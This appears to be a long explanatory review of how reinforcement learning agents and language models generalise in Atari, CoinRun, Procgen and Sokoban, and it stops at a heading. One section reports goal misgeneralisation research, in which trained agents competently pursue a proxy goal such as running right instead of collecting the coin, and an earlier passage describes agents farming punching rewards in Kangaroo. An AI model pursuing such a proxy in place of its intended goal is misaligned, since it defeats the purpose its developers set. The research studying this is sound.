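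Several of these modes are harder for anyone, so a lower score doesn't prove that the agent used a shortcut. So in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) focused on changes that make a game easier, or at least no harder. Their software, HackAtari, overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs. In one version of *Pong*, the opponent's paddle freezes while the ball travels towards the agent. In one version of *Freeway*, all the cars are stopped. In *Kangaroo*, the monkeys and their coconuts disappear, and in *Space Invaders*, the shields move one or three pixels to the right.

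The team tested DQN, three of its variants (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA on 17 games (12 for C51). The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames each, with sticky actions. Across about 30 changed versions, the interquartile mean of their human-normalised scores fell by about 50 percentage points for IMPALA and by 100 to 140 for the other five. IMPALA still averaged above the human reference, but it had a more complex network than the others, so its advantage may not come from its learning algorithm.

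To check that people could easily cope with the changes, the team recruited players online (the paper gives both 128 and 134 as the number) for 15 of the games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it and a changed version for 15 minutes each. Average scores were higher on the changed version in 13 games. They were slightly lower in *Bank Heist* and more clearly lower in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the maze had a new layout. IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the other agents' losses were larger.

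The people had some advantages over the agents. They always played the changed version last, after the most practice, and they could keep learning during those 15 minutes, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. This may exaggerate the human gains, but it doesn't explain why the agents scored lower on games that had become easier.

Some losses in score come from the game's rewards rather than from a visual shortcut. In *Kangaroo*, the player is supposed to climb to a trapped joey, but the game also gives points for punching monkeys. Agents learn to fight instead of climbing, which a person would see as misunderstanding the game, although the reward encourages it. Removing the monkeys therefore removes the agents' main source of points.

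### What people already know

People also recognise ladders, keys and enemies before they start. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a platform game, loosely modelled on *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to take a key to a door. They then redrew it in ways that hid familiar cues without changing the rules or the shortest route. A new group of 120 people played each version, with no instructions about the goal:

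| Change to the graphics | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Misleading objects, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 minutes |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 minutes |
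| All of these kinds of cue hidden | 20 minutes |

The full game was too hard for the learning agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested an agent with a novelty bonus on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 actions to finish the smaller game with ordinary graphics and 6,500 with disguised graphics. The agent needed about four million in either case. In separate tests, hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces the player could stand on made no significant difference to the agent. It took nearly twice as long only when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this slowdown to the agent's convolutional filters, which treat similar-looking things alike.

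These agents learned each version from scratch, so the experiment shows that they don't need familiar graphics to learn. A trained network may still fail when the graphics change.

*Human-level but not human-like*, a conference abstract by some of the same researchers, reports a more extreme case, in which an agent solved a game with no moving parts faster when it received only its own location than when it received the image. People also did better when everything but their location was hidden than when the graphics contradicted their expectations. Familiar cues can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

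### Which objects a network depends on

Importance maps failed to expose the *Pong* shortcut, but they can be more useful when researchers measure them systematically and test the resulting hypotheses. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on *Breakout*. They traced each network's output back through its layers to the pixels and added up the contributions of each object's pixels. They call each object's share of the total the network's "attention" to that object.

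At first, all four algorithms shifted attention from the bricks to the ball and paddle. Later, DQN and QR-DQN, a distributional relative of DQN, shifted it back, until about 60% of their attention was on the bricks. The figure for the actor-critic methods A2C and PPO was about 20%. The team then changed the colour of the bricks and calculated

change = (changed score − normal score) / normal score

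The result was close to −1, an almost total loss, for DQN and QR-DQN, and close to 0 for A2C and PPO. Changing the colour of the wall and the score display, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the four algorithms.

QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all scored around 400 in the normal game, so nobody could have told from the scores that QR-DQN was much more fragile. The cause is less certain, because the algorithms differ in many ways besides their attention to bricks. Further tests by Beylier and colleagues suggest that the replay memory is partly responsible. PPO resisted new brick colours but isn't robust in general, since PPO agents also learned the *Pong* shortcut.

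### Regularisation and further training

Regularisation, a standard remedy for overfitting, makes it harder for a network to fit the details of its training data. Farebrother and colleagues combined two forms of it. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each update, so that the network can't depend too heavily on a few of them. The other form adds a penalty for large weights θ:

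loss = usual DQN loss + (λ/2) × (sum of θ²)

Regularisation adds no knowledge of the game. On *Space Invaders* with moving shields, it raised the score of a network trained only on the default version from 259 to 456, but a network trained on the changed version reached 754. On *Breakout* with invisible bricks, it lowered the score from 43 to 31. On *Freeway* with heavy traffic, it raised the score from 0.2 to 5.8. Farebrother and colleagues count this as better than training from scratch, but it is barely better than holding the joystick up, and they had used *Freeway* to choose the strength of the regularisation.

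Regularisation helped much more with fine-tuning, in which the network continues learning in the changed game. After another 50 million frames, regularised networks beat new ones trained for 50 million frames on eight of the nine changed versions. On *Freeway* in heavy traffic they scored 25.4, while new networks scored 7.5 even after 100 million frames. The regularised networks had clearly learned something reusable in the first round of training. But fine-tuning took nearly ten more days of play for each version, whereas the people in the HackAtari study had 15 minutes.

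### Objects and relative positions

If an agent receives a list of objects instead of pixels, a change of colour or background need not affect it. The 2024 *Pong* study introduced agents of this kind, called SCoBots. They take each object's position, size and colour, calculate relations such as distance and speed, and use these relations to choose an action. A small network learns to make this choice, and the program then converts the network into a decision tree that a person can read.

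Researchers can also delete the input that the agent uses as a shortcut. When they removed the opponent's position from the *Pong* agent's inputs, the agent had to use the ball and no longer failed when the opponent was hidden or stood still. This fixes the shortcut completely, but someone has to find it first. The object lists also came straight from the emulator's memory, so the agent never had to find the ball on the screen.

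In the HackAtari tests, the SCoBots' interquartile mean fell by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 120 for PPO trained on pixels. The SCoBots lost less than 30% of their score on nine of the 15 games in the human comparison. New colours barely affected object-based agents, but most changes to the rules or behaviour of the game still caused large losses; an agent given the objects' positions can still learn the wrong relation between them.

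Most object-based agents receive positions measured from a corner of the screen. An agent that has learned to collect an object five pixels to its right near the top of the screen therefore has to learn the same thing again near the bottom. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, instead measure each object's position p and velocity v from an anchor, which in Atari games is usually the player:

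relative position = p(object) − p(player)

relative velocity = v(object) − v(player)

With the player at (40, 60) and an object at (45, 60), the relative position is (5, 0). If both are 20 pixels lower, it is still (5, 0). The team trained five agents on 13 games for 40 million frames each and then tested them on changed versions. The losses in the table come from ten games for each type of change:

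| Input | Type of network | Score relative to human | Loss when the whole scene shifts | Loss on HackAtari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Convolutional | 69% | 88% | 7% |
| Screen positions | Simple | 62% | 44% | 62% |
| Relative positions | Simple | 77% | 5% | 7% |
| Screen positions | Transformer | 54% | 50% | 30% |
| Relative positions | Transformer | 110% | 1% | 4% |

Relative positions helped both types of network in the normal and changed games. The near-perfect result for shifted scenes follows from the design, because subtracting the player's position removes the shift before the network receives its input. On HackAtari, which is a better test, the best object-based agent was only slightly ahead of the pixel-based one.

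That small loss for pixels is surprising after the large drops in the 2025 study. Part of the difference may come from the measure. Derstroff and colleagues count points above the lowest possible score, while the 2025 study counted points above random play. Suppose an agent's score falls from 700 to 200, random play earns 150 and the lowest possible score is 0. The agent keeps 29% of its score by Derstroff and colleagues' measure but 9% by the 2025 study's. The two studies also used different sets of games and amounts of training, so their percentages are not comparable.

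The method adds prior knowledge in the form of a perfect list of objects and an anchor chosen by a person. In a simple game of tag that the team designed, the agent made 22.4 catches per game with itself as the anchor, 1.8 with ordinary screen positions, and 0.7 with an irrelevant moving object as the anchor.

### Training on changed versions

A more direct remedy would be to vary the game during training. If the opponent in *Pong* sometimes stops moving or disappears, an agent that follows the opponent's paddle loses points, so the reward discourages the shortcut. This also adds human knowledge, because someone has to decide what to vary, and it may leave shortcuts that none of the variants expose.

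*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) provides the tools for such training. It contains more than 45 Atari games rewritten as code that runs on graphics processors, so researchers can edit the rules directly. They can move the ladders in *Kangaroo*, for example, or penalise the agent for punching. PPO can train on 100 million steps in under an hour on one such processor, or in under 17 minutes if it receives object lists instead of pixels.

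So far the team has used JAXtari only to reproduce the problem. PPO agents trained on 15 unmodified games scored lower on most of the changed versions. The paper proposes training on randomly varied games but doesn't test it, so how much of the lost score this would recover is still unknown. The paper also notes that some changes alter the goal or the best strategy, so a lower score on those is not necessarily a failure to generalise.

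The rewritten games closely copy the originals but differ slightly in timing and randomness. The team says that even these small differences prevent an agent trained on one version of a game from transferring directly to the other.

### Whether the agents had a fair chance

An agent that has only ever played standard *Pong* earns the same reward whether it follows the ball or the opponent's paddle. One could therefore argue that its failure to generalise is unsurprising, because its training never required it to. Human players have watched objects move and collide all their lives, and the 20-minute games in Dubey and colleagues' experiment suggest how much that experience helps them.

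This explains the failures well, but it leaves open whether the same algorithms would fail after more varied training, a question researchers have studied mainly with procedurally generated games. Accepting this explanation also means accepting that a high score on one fixed game is weak evidence that the agent has learned the rules as a person understands them. The standard test doesn't measure how well an agent generalises past experience to new situations, although the original DQN paper described the task that way, as Delfosse and colleagues noted in 2025.

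### The same games on another robot

Performance can drop even when the game stays the same. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues at Keen Technologies, 2026) describes a robot that plays by moving a real joystick while a camera films the screen. An emulator normally waits for the agent to act, but here the game keeps running. About 165 milliseconds, or ten frames, pass between a change on the screen and the joystick's response, not counting the time a network needs to choose an action.

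Agents learned directly on the robot, using Q-learning with a replay memory and a target network. They improved at all six games tested, including *Pong*, *Seaquest* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, in five and a half hours of play each. The team then moved policies trained for six hours to a second robot of the same design. Scores fell on all six games, and fell most where timing mattered. In *Pong*, the agent moved its paddle towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it.

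This failure differs from the *Pong* shortcut because the agent still moved towards the ball, but its timing was too closely fitted to one machine. Performance improved in the two games where the team let the agents continue learning on the second robot.

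## Training on many levels and testing on new ones

Procedurally generated games can supply the variety that a fixed Atari game lacks. A program builds each level from a number called a seed, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others from the same program. The difference between the two results is the generalisation gap:

generalisation gap = success on training levels − success on new levels

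An agent that solves 98% of its training levels and 71% of new ones has a gap of 27 percentage points. The same generator makes both sets, so the new levels are no harder on average. Apart from chance, the gap therefore measures how much the agent has learned that holds only for its training levels. A lower score on a changed Atari game is more difficult to interpret, because the changed version may simply be harder. Splitting the levels of an existing game into training and test sets doesn't work well either. A 2018 benchmark did this with *Sonic the Hedgehog*, but it had so few training levels that agents hardly generalised at all and progress was hard to measure.

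### How many levels close the gap

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game designed to measure the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones. The player starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle or monster ends the attempt, and the coin is the only reward.

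The team trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. One further agent had an unlimited supply and met about two million different levels. The whole experiment used two networks, the three-layer convolutional network from the 2015 version of DQN and a deeper one from IMPALA. These are the percentages of levels solved, averaged over five runs:

| Training levels | Three-layer, training | Three-layer, new | Deeper, training | Deeper, new |
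|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved almost all of those levels but only two-thirds of new ones. The gap between these success rates fell below 2 percentage points at 4,000 training levels for the deeper network and at 16,000 for the three-layer network. The three-layer network's gap narrowed partly because its success on the training levels dropped by 10 points. Even with unlimited training levels, it failed on one level in ten, so a small gap doesn't by itself mean that an agent plays well.

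Other games needed more levels. In one, the agent moved through randomly generated mazes, seeing only the 9 × 9 block of squares around it and having to remember the rest. The deeper network with an added memory still had a gap of 12 points after training on 16,000 mazes, but the gap fell below one point after training on 64,000.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried several standard remedies for overfitting on 500 CoinRun levels. Dropout and a penalty on large weights, which Farebrother and colleagues had tested on Atari games, both narrowed the gap. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped most, although those runs were twice as long as the ones with the weight penalty.

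CoinRun became the first of 16 games in the Procgen benchmark. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues designed Procgen to be about as varied as the Atari collection and described it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

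One experiment imitated how Atari agents train. Each attempt started at the same first level and followed the same sequence until the agent failed. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, though they rarely got past the twentieth. When the levels were then put in random order, the agents' scores showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. A rising score on a fixed sequence of levels can therefore come almost entirely from memorising that sequence.

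The team also found that doubling or quadrupling the number of channels in each layer of the IMPALA network, which gives roughly 4 or 16 times as many weights, made agents learn faster and do better on new levels. Agents with DQN's three-layer network almost completely failed to learn across the 16 games. All of these agents were trained with PPO, so the network alone made a large difference. This supports the suspicion that IMPALA lost less performance than other agents on HackAtari's changed Atari games because of its network, not its learning algorithm.

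### Sokoban with fewer levels

Guez and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Sokoban. They trained their recurrent network DRC(3,3) and the smaller DRC(1,1) on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 of the unfiltered Boxoban levels and tested them all on the same new levels.

With 10,000 training levels, the gap between training and test performance was 6.5 points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for DRC(1,1). DRC(3,3) had the smaller gap even though it has about 300,000 more weights, and so more capacity to memorise levels. It also does about three times as much computation per move, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of network size from that of computation.

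A difference in how well the networks explored can't fully explain the result. Guez and colleagues also trained both networks to copy an expert's moves, which removes the need to discover solutions. With small training sets, both networks made similar numbers of errors on the levels they had practised, but DRC(3,3) still did better on new ones. Reinforcement learning gave similar results in Boxworld, a puzzle about opening coloured boxes with matching keys.

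Networks trained on 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their training levels than networks trained on more levels did. In supervised learning, a small training set is usually easier to fit. But a reinforcement learning agent isn't given the solutions, so it has to solve a level itself at least once before it can learn how. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set of levels works as a natural curriculum.

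Cobbe and colleagues give the same explanation for similar results in many of their games, and add that it requires the agent to generalise within the training set. An agent that only memorises the easy levels learns nothing that would help it to a first success on a harder one. They had already seen the pattern in a version of CoinRun with several coins per level, where the average score on the training levels was 14.0 with 100 levels, 10.4 with 1,600 and 16.0 with an unlimited supply. The agent could memorise 100 levels, but 1,600 were apparently too many to memorise and too few for it to learn the general skill well. The explanation fits these figures, but both teams offer it as an untested interpretation.

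### More boxes

All of these tests use new levels of the same kind as the training levels. Guez and colleagues also took networks trained only on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with up to seven, on boards of the same size. With seven boxes, the share of levels solved fell by 3.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3), which still solved over 90%, and by 18.5 points for DRC(1,1), to below 80%. Weber and colleagues had reported a drop of 34 points for I2A, the agent that simulates possible futures before each move. That figure comes from a separate study with different training, so only the size of the difference is informative.

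Later work on path channels makes DRC's result less surprising. The network's filters start a route at every box and every target, however many there are. Extra boxes make one route more likely to block another, but DRC(3,3) evidently handled most of these conflicts.

### Larger boards

DRC can't play on a larger board unless it is modified. Its convolutional layers can process a board of any size, but the final layers, which turn their output into a move, work only for a board of 10 × 10 squares.

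Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced the final layers. They trained probes to read the next move from the last convolutional layer at each square, then combined the readings from the whole board into one choice. They trained the weights of this combination to reproduce the original network's moves on 3,000 Boxoban levels, without retraining the convolutional layers. The new output stage produced the same move as the old one 77.9% of the time in unseen medium levels.

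They then tried the altered network on a public collection of levels that people had designed, allowing 1,000 steps per level:

| Size of level | Levels | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No side longer than 10 | 486 | 221 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 | 203 | 38 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 484 | 64 | 13% |

The largest levels the network solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of a Boxoban level, but it failed on most of the collection. Size is only part of the reason, because it also failed on more than half of the levels that would have fitted on its original board. Many of these levels are hard for people too, and the network did best on sets that people find easy, such as one made for children. The imperfect output stage probably caused some of the failures as well.

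The team built zig-zag boards to separate size from difficulty. On these boards, the player must push boxes from the left side through vertical lanes to targets on the right. The puzzle is straightforward at any size, and a larger board only makes the route longer. The network solved every board up to 15 × 15 and none that were larger. On the larger boards, it pushed the boxes through some of the lanes but never completed the route.

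Extra thinking steps made no difference, though they should have helped if the network had only needed more time to extend the route across a larger board.

### Strengthening the route-building weights

In their study of path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues traced this problem to the values that mark a box's route. On large boards, these values shrank as the filters extended the route, and after 10 to 15 squares they were too weak to extend it further.

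A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each extension passes on 80% of the value. After 15 squares, only 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%, is left. If the filters are 1.2 times as strong, each extension passes on 96%, and 54% is left after the same distance. If they are 1.4 times as strong, each extension passes on 112%, so the value grows. In the real network, gates also control the values, but it behaved in a broadly similar way.

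The team multiplied the weights of the filters that update the network's memory by a constant factor, without further training, a method they call weight steering. The altered network solved zig-zag boards up to 25 × 25. It also solved a 40 × 40 version of a level in which the first route runs into a wall and the network has to find another. The unaltered network had solved that level at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30.

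The paper is inconsistent about the factor. Its main text says that 1.4 let the network solve the 40 × 40 level, while the detailed account gives 1.2 and shows the network failing with 1.4, as the plan got stuck in a loop and the values elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. The detailed account is more likely to be right, since it describes both settings and illustrates the failure.

On these boards, then, the main limit was the strength of the weights, not the route-finding procedure. Training had made the weights strong enough for a 10 × 10 board but had not rewarded the network for making them stronger. The same filters could build a much longer route once its values stopped fading.

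On much larger boards, the values faded again even in the altered network, and raising the factor further made the network unreliable. Scaling all of the network's weights worked less well, so the researchers had to know which ones to change. They demonstrated the repair on boards where the main difficulty is a long route, so stronger weights may not help with the crowded levels that people design, where the order of the pushes matters more.

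### The right skill and the wrong goal

In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is at the right-hand end of every training and test level. An agent that heads for the coin and one that just runs to the right get the same scores, so the generalisation gap doesn't show which behaviour an agent has learned.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 ordinary levels, far more than the deeper network had needed to close the gap. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place instead of at the end. The agents still avoided obstacles and monsters competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

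Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new situation but appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts senselessly. They think goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do much more harm than an incompetent one.

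How often an agent gets the coin can be misleading, because the coin is often in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of them, while a policy that ignored the screen and only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from surviving better. In one level, it jumped against the end wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

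The coin had always been beside that wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than just to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just in front of the wall, with no clear difference between when a coin was visible and when it wasn't. The part of the agent that chooses actions had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being near the wall.

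The same happened in other games. In one maze game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the team reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was carrying.

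"Goal" may not be the right word for any of this, since "run right and avoid obstacles" could equally describe a habit. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test of whether the agent's behaviour is more probable if it is pursuing some reward or if it is following an arbitrary fixed rule. But they applied it only to artificial paths in a small grid world, and they concede that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger ones. They also say their results don't show mesa-optimisation, the internal pursuit of a goal, which some researchers attribute to DRC.

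As with the *Pong* agent that followed its opponent's paddle, nothing in training showed which rule was intended. In another maze, the agent learned to go to a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which is hard to call a mistake because following colour and following shape both fit its training.

More varied training helps if it varies the right thing. The 100,000 levels had different layouts, but the coin was always in the same place. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. More variation was needed in mazes, where an agent trained with cheese near the top right corner kept relying on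 that location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

Someone has to notice the coincidence before they can remove it from training. Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the agent after its original training. Their method, ACE, compared images from the new levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training. It produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at an example of each and chose one, and the agent then trained on that goal without receiving any real reward. It got the coin in 71.7% of levels, or 65.4% when it pursued both goals and no person chose between them. ACE belongs to the researchers' company, Aligned AI, and the paper doesn't explain how ACE produces the candidate goals.

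## General-purpose language and vision models on the same games

Almost every agent so far has trained on the game it later played. Companies train large language models mostly on text, and many of them also on images, to handle many kinds of tasks. A researcher can give such a model written instructions and a few frames of a game, then ask for the next action. This tests how well the model plays without practice, although its training text probably includes descriptions of games such as *Breakout*.

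### Thirty seconds of Atari

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 Atari games. For each decision, a program sends the model the game's rules and controls, the current frame, the last three turns, and up to three earlier turns that changed the score or lost a life. The model replies with a short written thought and one to ten actions, each lasting three frames. The game pauses until the model replies, so response time doesn't affect play. A run with Gemini 3.1 Pro took about 140 queries and cost roughly $2.60.

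Each model played ten 30-second runs per game. If a game ended early, it restarted immediately so that cautious players would not get more time to score. The team counts 30 frames per second, half the console's real rate, so a run seems to cover only about 15 seconds of ordinary play.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks of the nine, and random play was near the bottom. Specialised PPO agents were available for 16 of the games and ranked first on 14, as expected, since they had trained on those games and the models had never practised them. The reasons for the models' mistakes are more interesting, because the models had written rules and no time limit.

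To find those reasons, Fu and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions about frames from ten of the games. Some were about a single frame, some about movement (such as which way a fish was swimming) and some about the right next action. These are some of the results, with each model's reasoning effort in brackets:

| Model | Objects and positions | Movement | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (off) | 88% | 51% | 48% |
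| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 65% | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (low) | 100% | 69% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 (low) | 91% | 74% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 (high) | 91% | 73% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 88% | 93% | 98% |

Most of the models that played were worse at judging how objects moved than at recognising them. In one turn of *Breakout*, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the ball as heading down and right when it was heading down and left, then moved the paddle right five times.

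Fu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model that did not play, to judge 300 turns by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found mistakes in 106 turns. In 75 of these, the player had misjudged what something was, where it was or how it was moving. Only one mistake was about the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol can also misread frames, so the counts are approximate, but they suggest that mistakes usually came from misreading the screen rather than from poor strategy.

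Outdated information caused some of these errors. In *Freeway*, GPT-5.4 described a car as still to the right of the chicken when it had already passed to the left. The team retested the models on 28 turns with errors of this kind, using either the full history or only the current frame. The models made a spatial error in 11 cases with the full history and in three with only the current frame. DQN also received earlier frames, but it had millions of updates to learn how to use them.

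Written feedback had mixed effects. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it had lost a life helped it in *Breakout*, because without the notice it sometimes failed to press the button that serves the next ball. In *Assault*, however, GPT-5.4 Mini read an old notice about a successful shot and kept firing upwards after its target had moved aside. Reliance on outdated text accounted for 22% of the observed failures in two weaker models and 5% in two stronger ones.

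Giving a model a longer record of the game could make it play worse. When the team gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the entire run so far instead of a short selection, it got stuck in a loop in *Breakout*. In the second half of its runs, it spent 49% of its turns doing nothing, compared with 0.7% when it was given the selection.

AtariBench's rankings do not show how well the best current models can play. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not play the games, answered 93% of the movement questions correctly, compared with 74% for the best model that did play. OpenAI has since released stronger models. Answering questions well doesn't guarantee good play, but movement was the largest source of mistakes, so the gap between general-purpose models and the PPO agents may well be smaller now.

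### A corridor with one box

In Sokoban nothing moves by itself, and a level fits into a few lines of text. Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026), in *SokoBench*, removed nearly all the remaining difficulty. Each of their levels is a straight corridor with one box:

```
#########
#@  $  .#
#########
```

The only sensible plan here is to move right five times. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long, in steps of five, and each appeared in four orientations. The model received the level and one worked example, then had to write out every move without seeing the results. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the shortest solution exactly.

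The team tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-oss 120B and a version of GPT-5. The paper's description of the experiment names GPT-5, but its results are for the smaller GPT-5-mini. Accuracy fell steadily once a solution needed more than about 25 moves, and the models failed almost completely on the longest corridors. In many failed attempts, the models repeated the same reasoning until they reached the answer length limit.

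Monti and colleagues suggest that the models lose count. If a model has a small chance p of slipping at each square, its chance of getting a corridor of length ℓ right is about

(1 − p)^ℓ

With p = 2%, the formula gives 60% for 25 squares and 13% for 100. It doesn't explain GPT-5-mini's unexpectedly good result at a length of 50, but the model may have memorised something similar.

The team then gave GPT-5-mini a planning tool. The model only had to describe the level in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and a conventional planner found the moves. Accuracy declined more gradually as corridors got longer, but the overall improvement was modest. The planner rejected a faulty description only seven times in 320 trials. More often, it solved the problem it received, but the model had described a corridor of the wrong length.

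Most of the difficulty remained when the planner did the planning. This is strong evidence for the counting explanation and weakens the paper's broader claim of "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". DRC never had to count squares, because it saw the board again after every move. A language model that also saw the board after every move would only need to keep pushing until the box reached the target.

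On real puzzles, results vary widely between models. Monti and colleagues cite an earlier study in which OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10% to 12% of Sokoban levels alone and about 43% with an external planner. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of how models respond to advice, reports an average of 66.7% on its own puzzles, with a standard deviation of 25.8 points between models. The studies used different levels, so the figures don't measure progress, and both 2026 papers predate the strongest current models.

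### Practising on other games

Researchers can also train a model on one game before it plays another. *Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called ViGaL, which uses reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that accepts images, on two simple tasks. In Snake, the model had to name the best and worst next moves on a 10 × 10 board. In the other task, it had to tell whether a 3D object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the right format earned another 0.1.

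The trained model then played seven Atari games it had not been trained on, under the rules of Atari-GPT, a 2024 test that adds up an agent's rewards over 1,000 steps. It scored 2,251 points in total, up from 1,253 before training. The total is a sum of raw scores, and *Ms. Pac-Man* alone accounts for 700 of the 998 extra points, though Xie and colleagues call the result "remarkably impressive" generalisation. *Space Invaders* rose from 85 to 280, *Pong* stayed at −26, and *Breakout* fell from 9 to 0. Five of the seven scores went up, so some of what the model learned may have carried over, but it is hard to say how much without any measure of the variation between runs.

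The main purpose of the work was to improve the model's answers to mathematical questions with pictures. It provides better evidence on those questions than on Atari, where its evidence is limited.

### Writing a program that plays

Language models are much better at writing programs than at playing games directly. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a Python program that took the current positions, sizes and velocities of the objects on the screen and returned an action. After each game, the model read the recording and the score and rewrote the program. This continued for 20 games.

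In *Pong*, an early version moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The next version aimed at

target height = ball's height + 5 × ball's vertical speed

and also positioned the paddle more precisely. The score rose from −8 to +18 in one revision. The program had taken seven queries and about 25,000 steps of play to find, and it chose each action in 11 millionths of a second. When the researchers asked the model itself for every action, it took 1.3 seconds per action and scored −17.

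The programs beat PPO agents trained for 100,000 steps on all six Atari games. After 20 million steps, PPO was ahead on *Pong*, *Breakout* and *Freeway*, but the programs still led on *Space Invaders*, *Asterix* and *Fishing Derby*. The comparison favours the programs because separate software had already found the objects and each score is the best single game in a run of 20. Most revisions did worse than the best program up to that point.

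The alternative is to write the game's rules as code and plan with them. The code is a world model, like MuZero's or Dreamer's, but people can read it. This method did badly on *Pong*, where WorldCoder scored −19 and PoE-World scored −17 despite having a human demonstration. Ahmed and colleagues note that errors compound in these models too. A short formula for where the ball is going is enough to play *Pong*, so simulating the whole game adds more chances for error than useful foresight.

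These programs don't have to find the objects, which is a large part of the work. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?*, asked 13 models to write programs for 16 browser games, including the code that interprets the pixels. Their combined measure multiplies a score for reading the screen by a score for strategy, so a zero on either makes the result zero. The best model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, reached 0.265 out of 1. The strategy code was tested with perfect information about the screen, so this is not a score for complete programs. The 13 models also did not include the strongest of the time, such as GPT-6 Astra.

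A program written by a language model can be as brittle as a trained network, but it is easier to repair. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra write programs for 16 tasks, including four small grid puzzles in which the player sees only the nearest 7 × 7 squares. The programs solved all four puzzles every time, whether or not the model could read the puzzles' source code. When the researchers reduced the view to 5 × 5 squares, success fell to between 0% and 1%. Success returned to at least 98% after one rewrite, with access to the source code but no further play. By contrast, fine-tuning a DQN for a changed Atari game took days of extra play.

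### Learning an unfamiliar game

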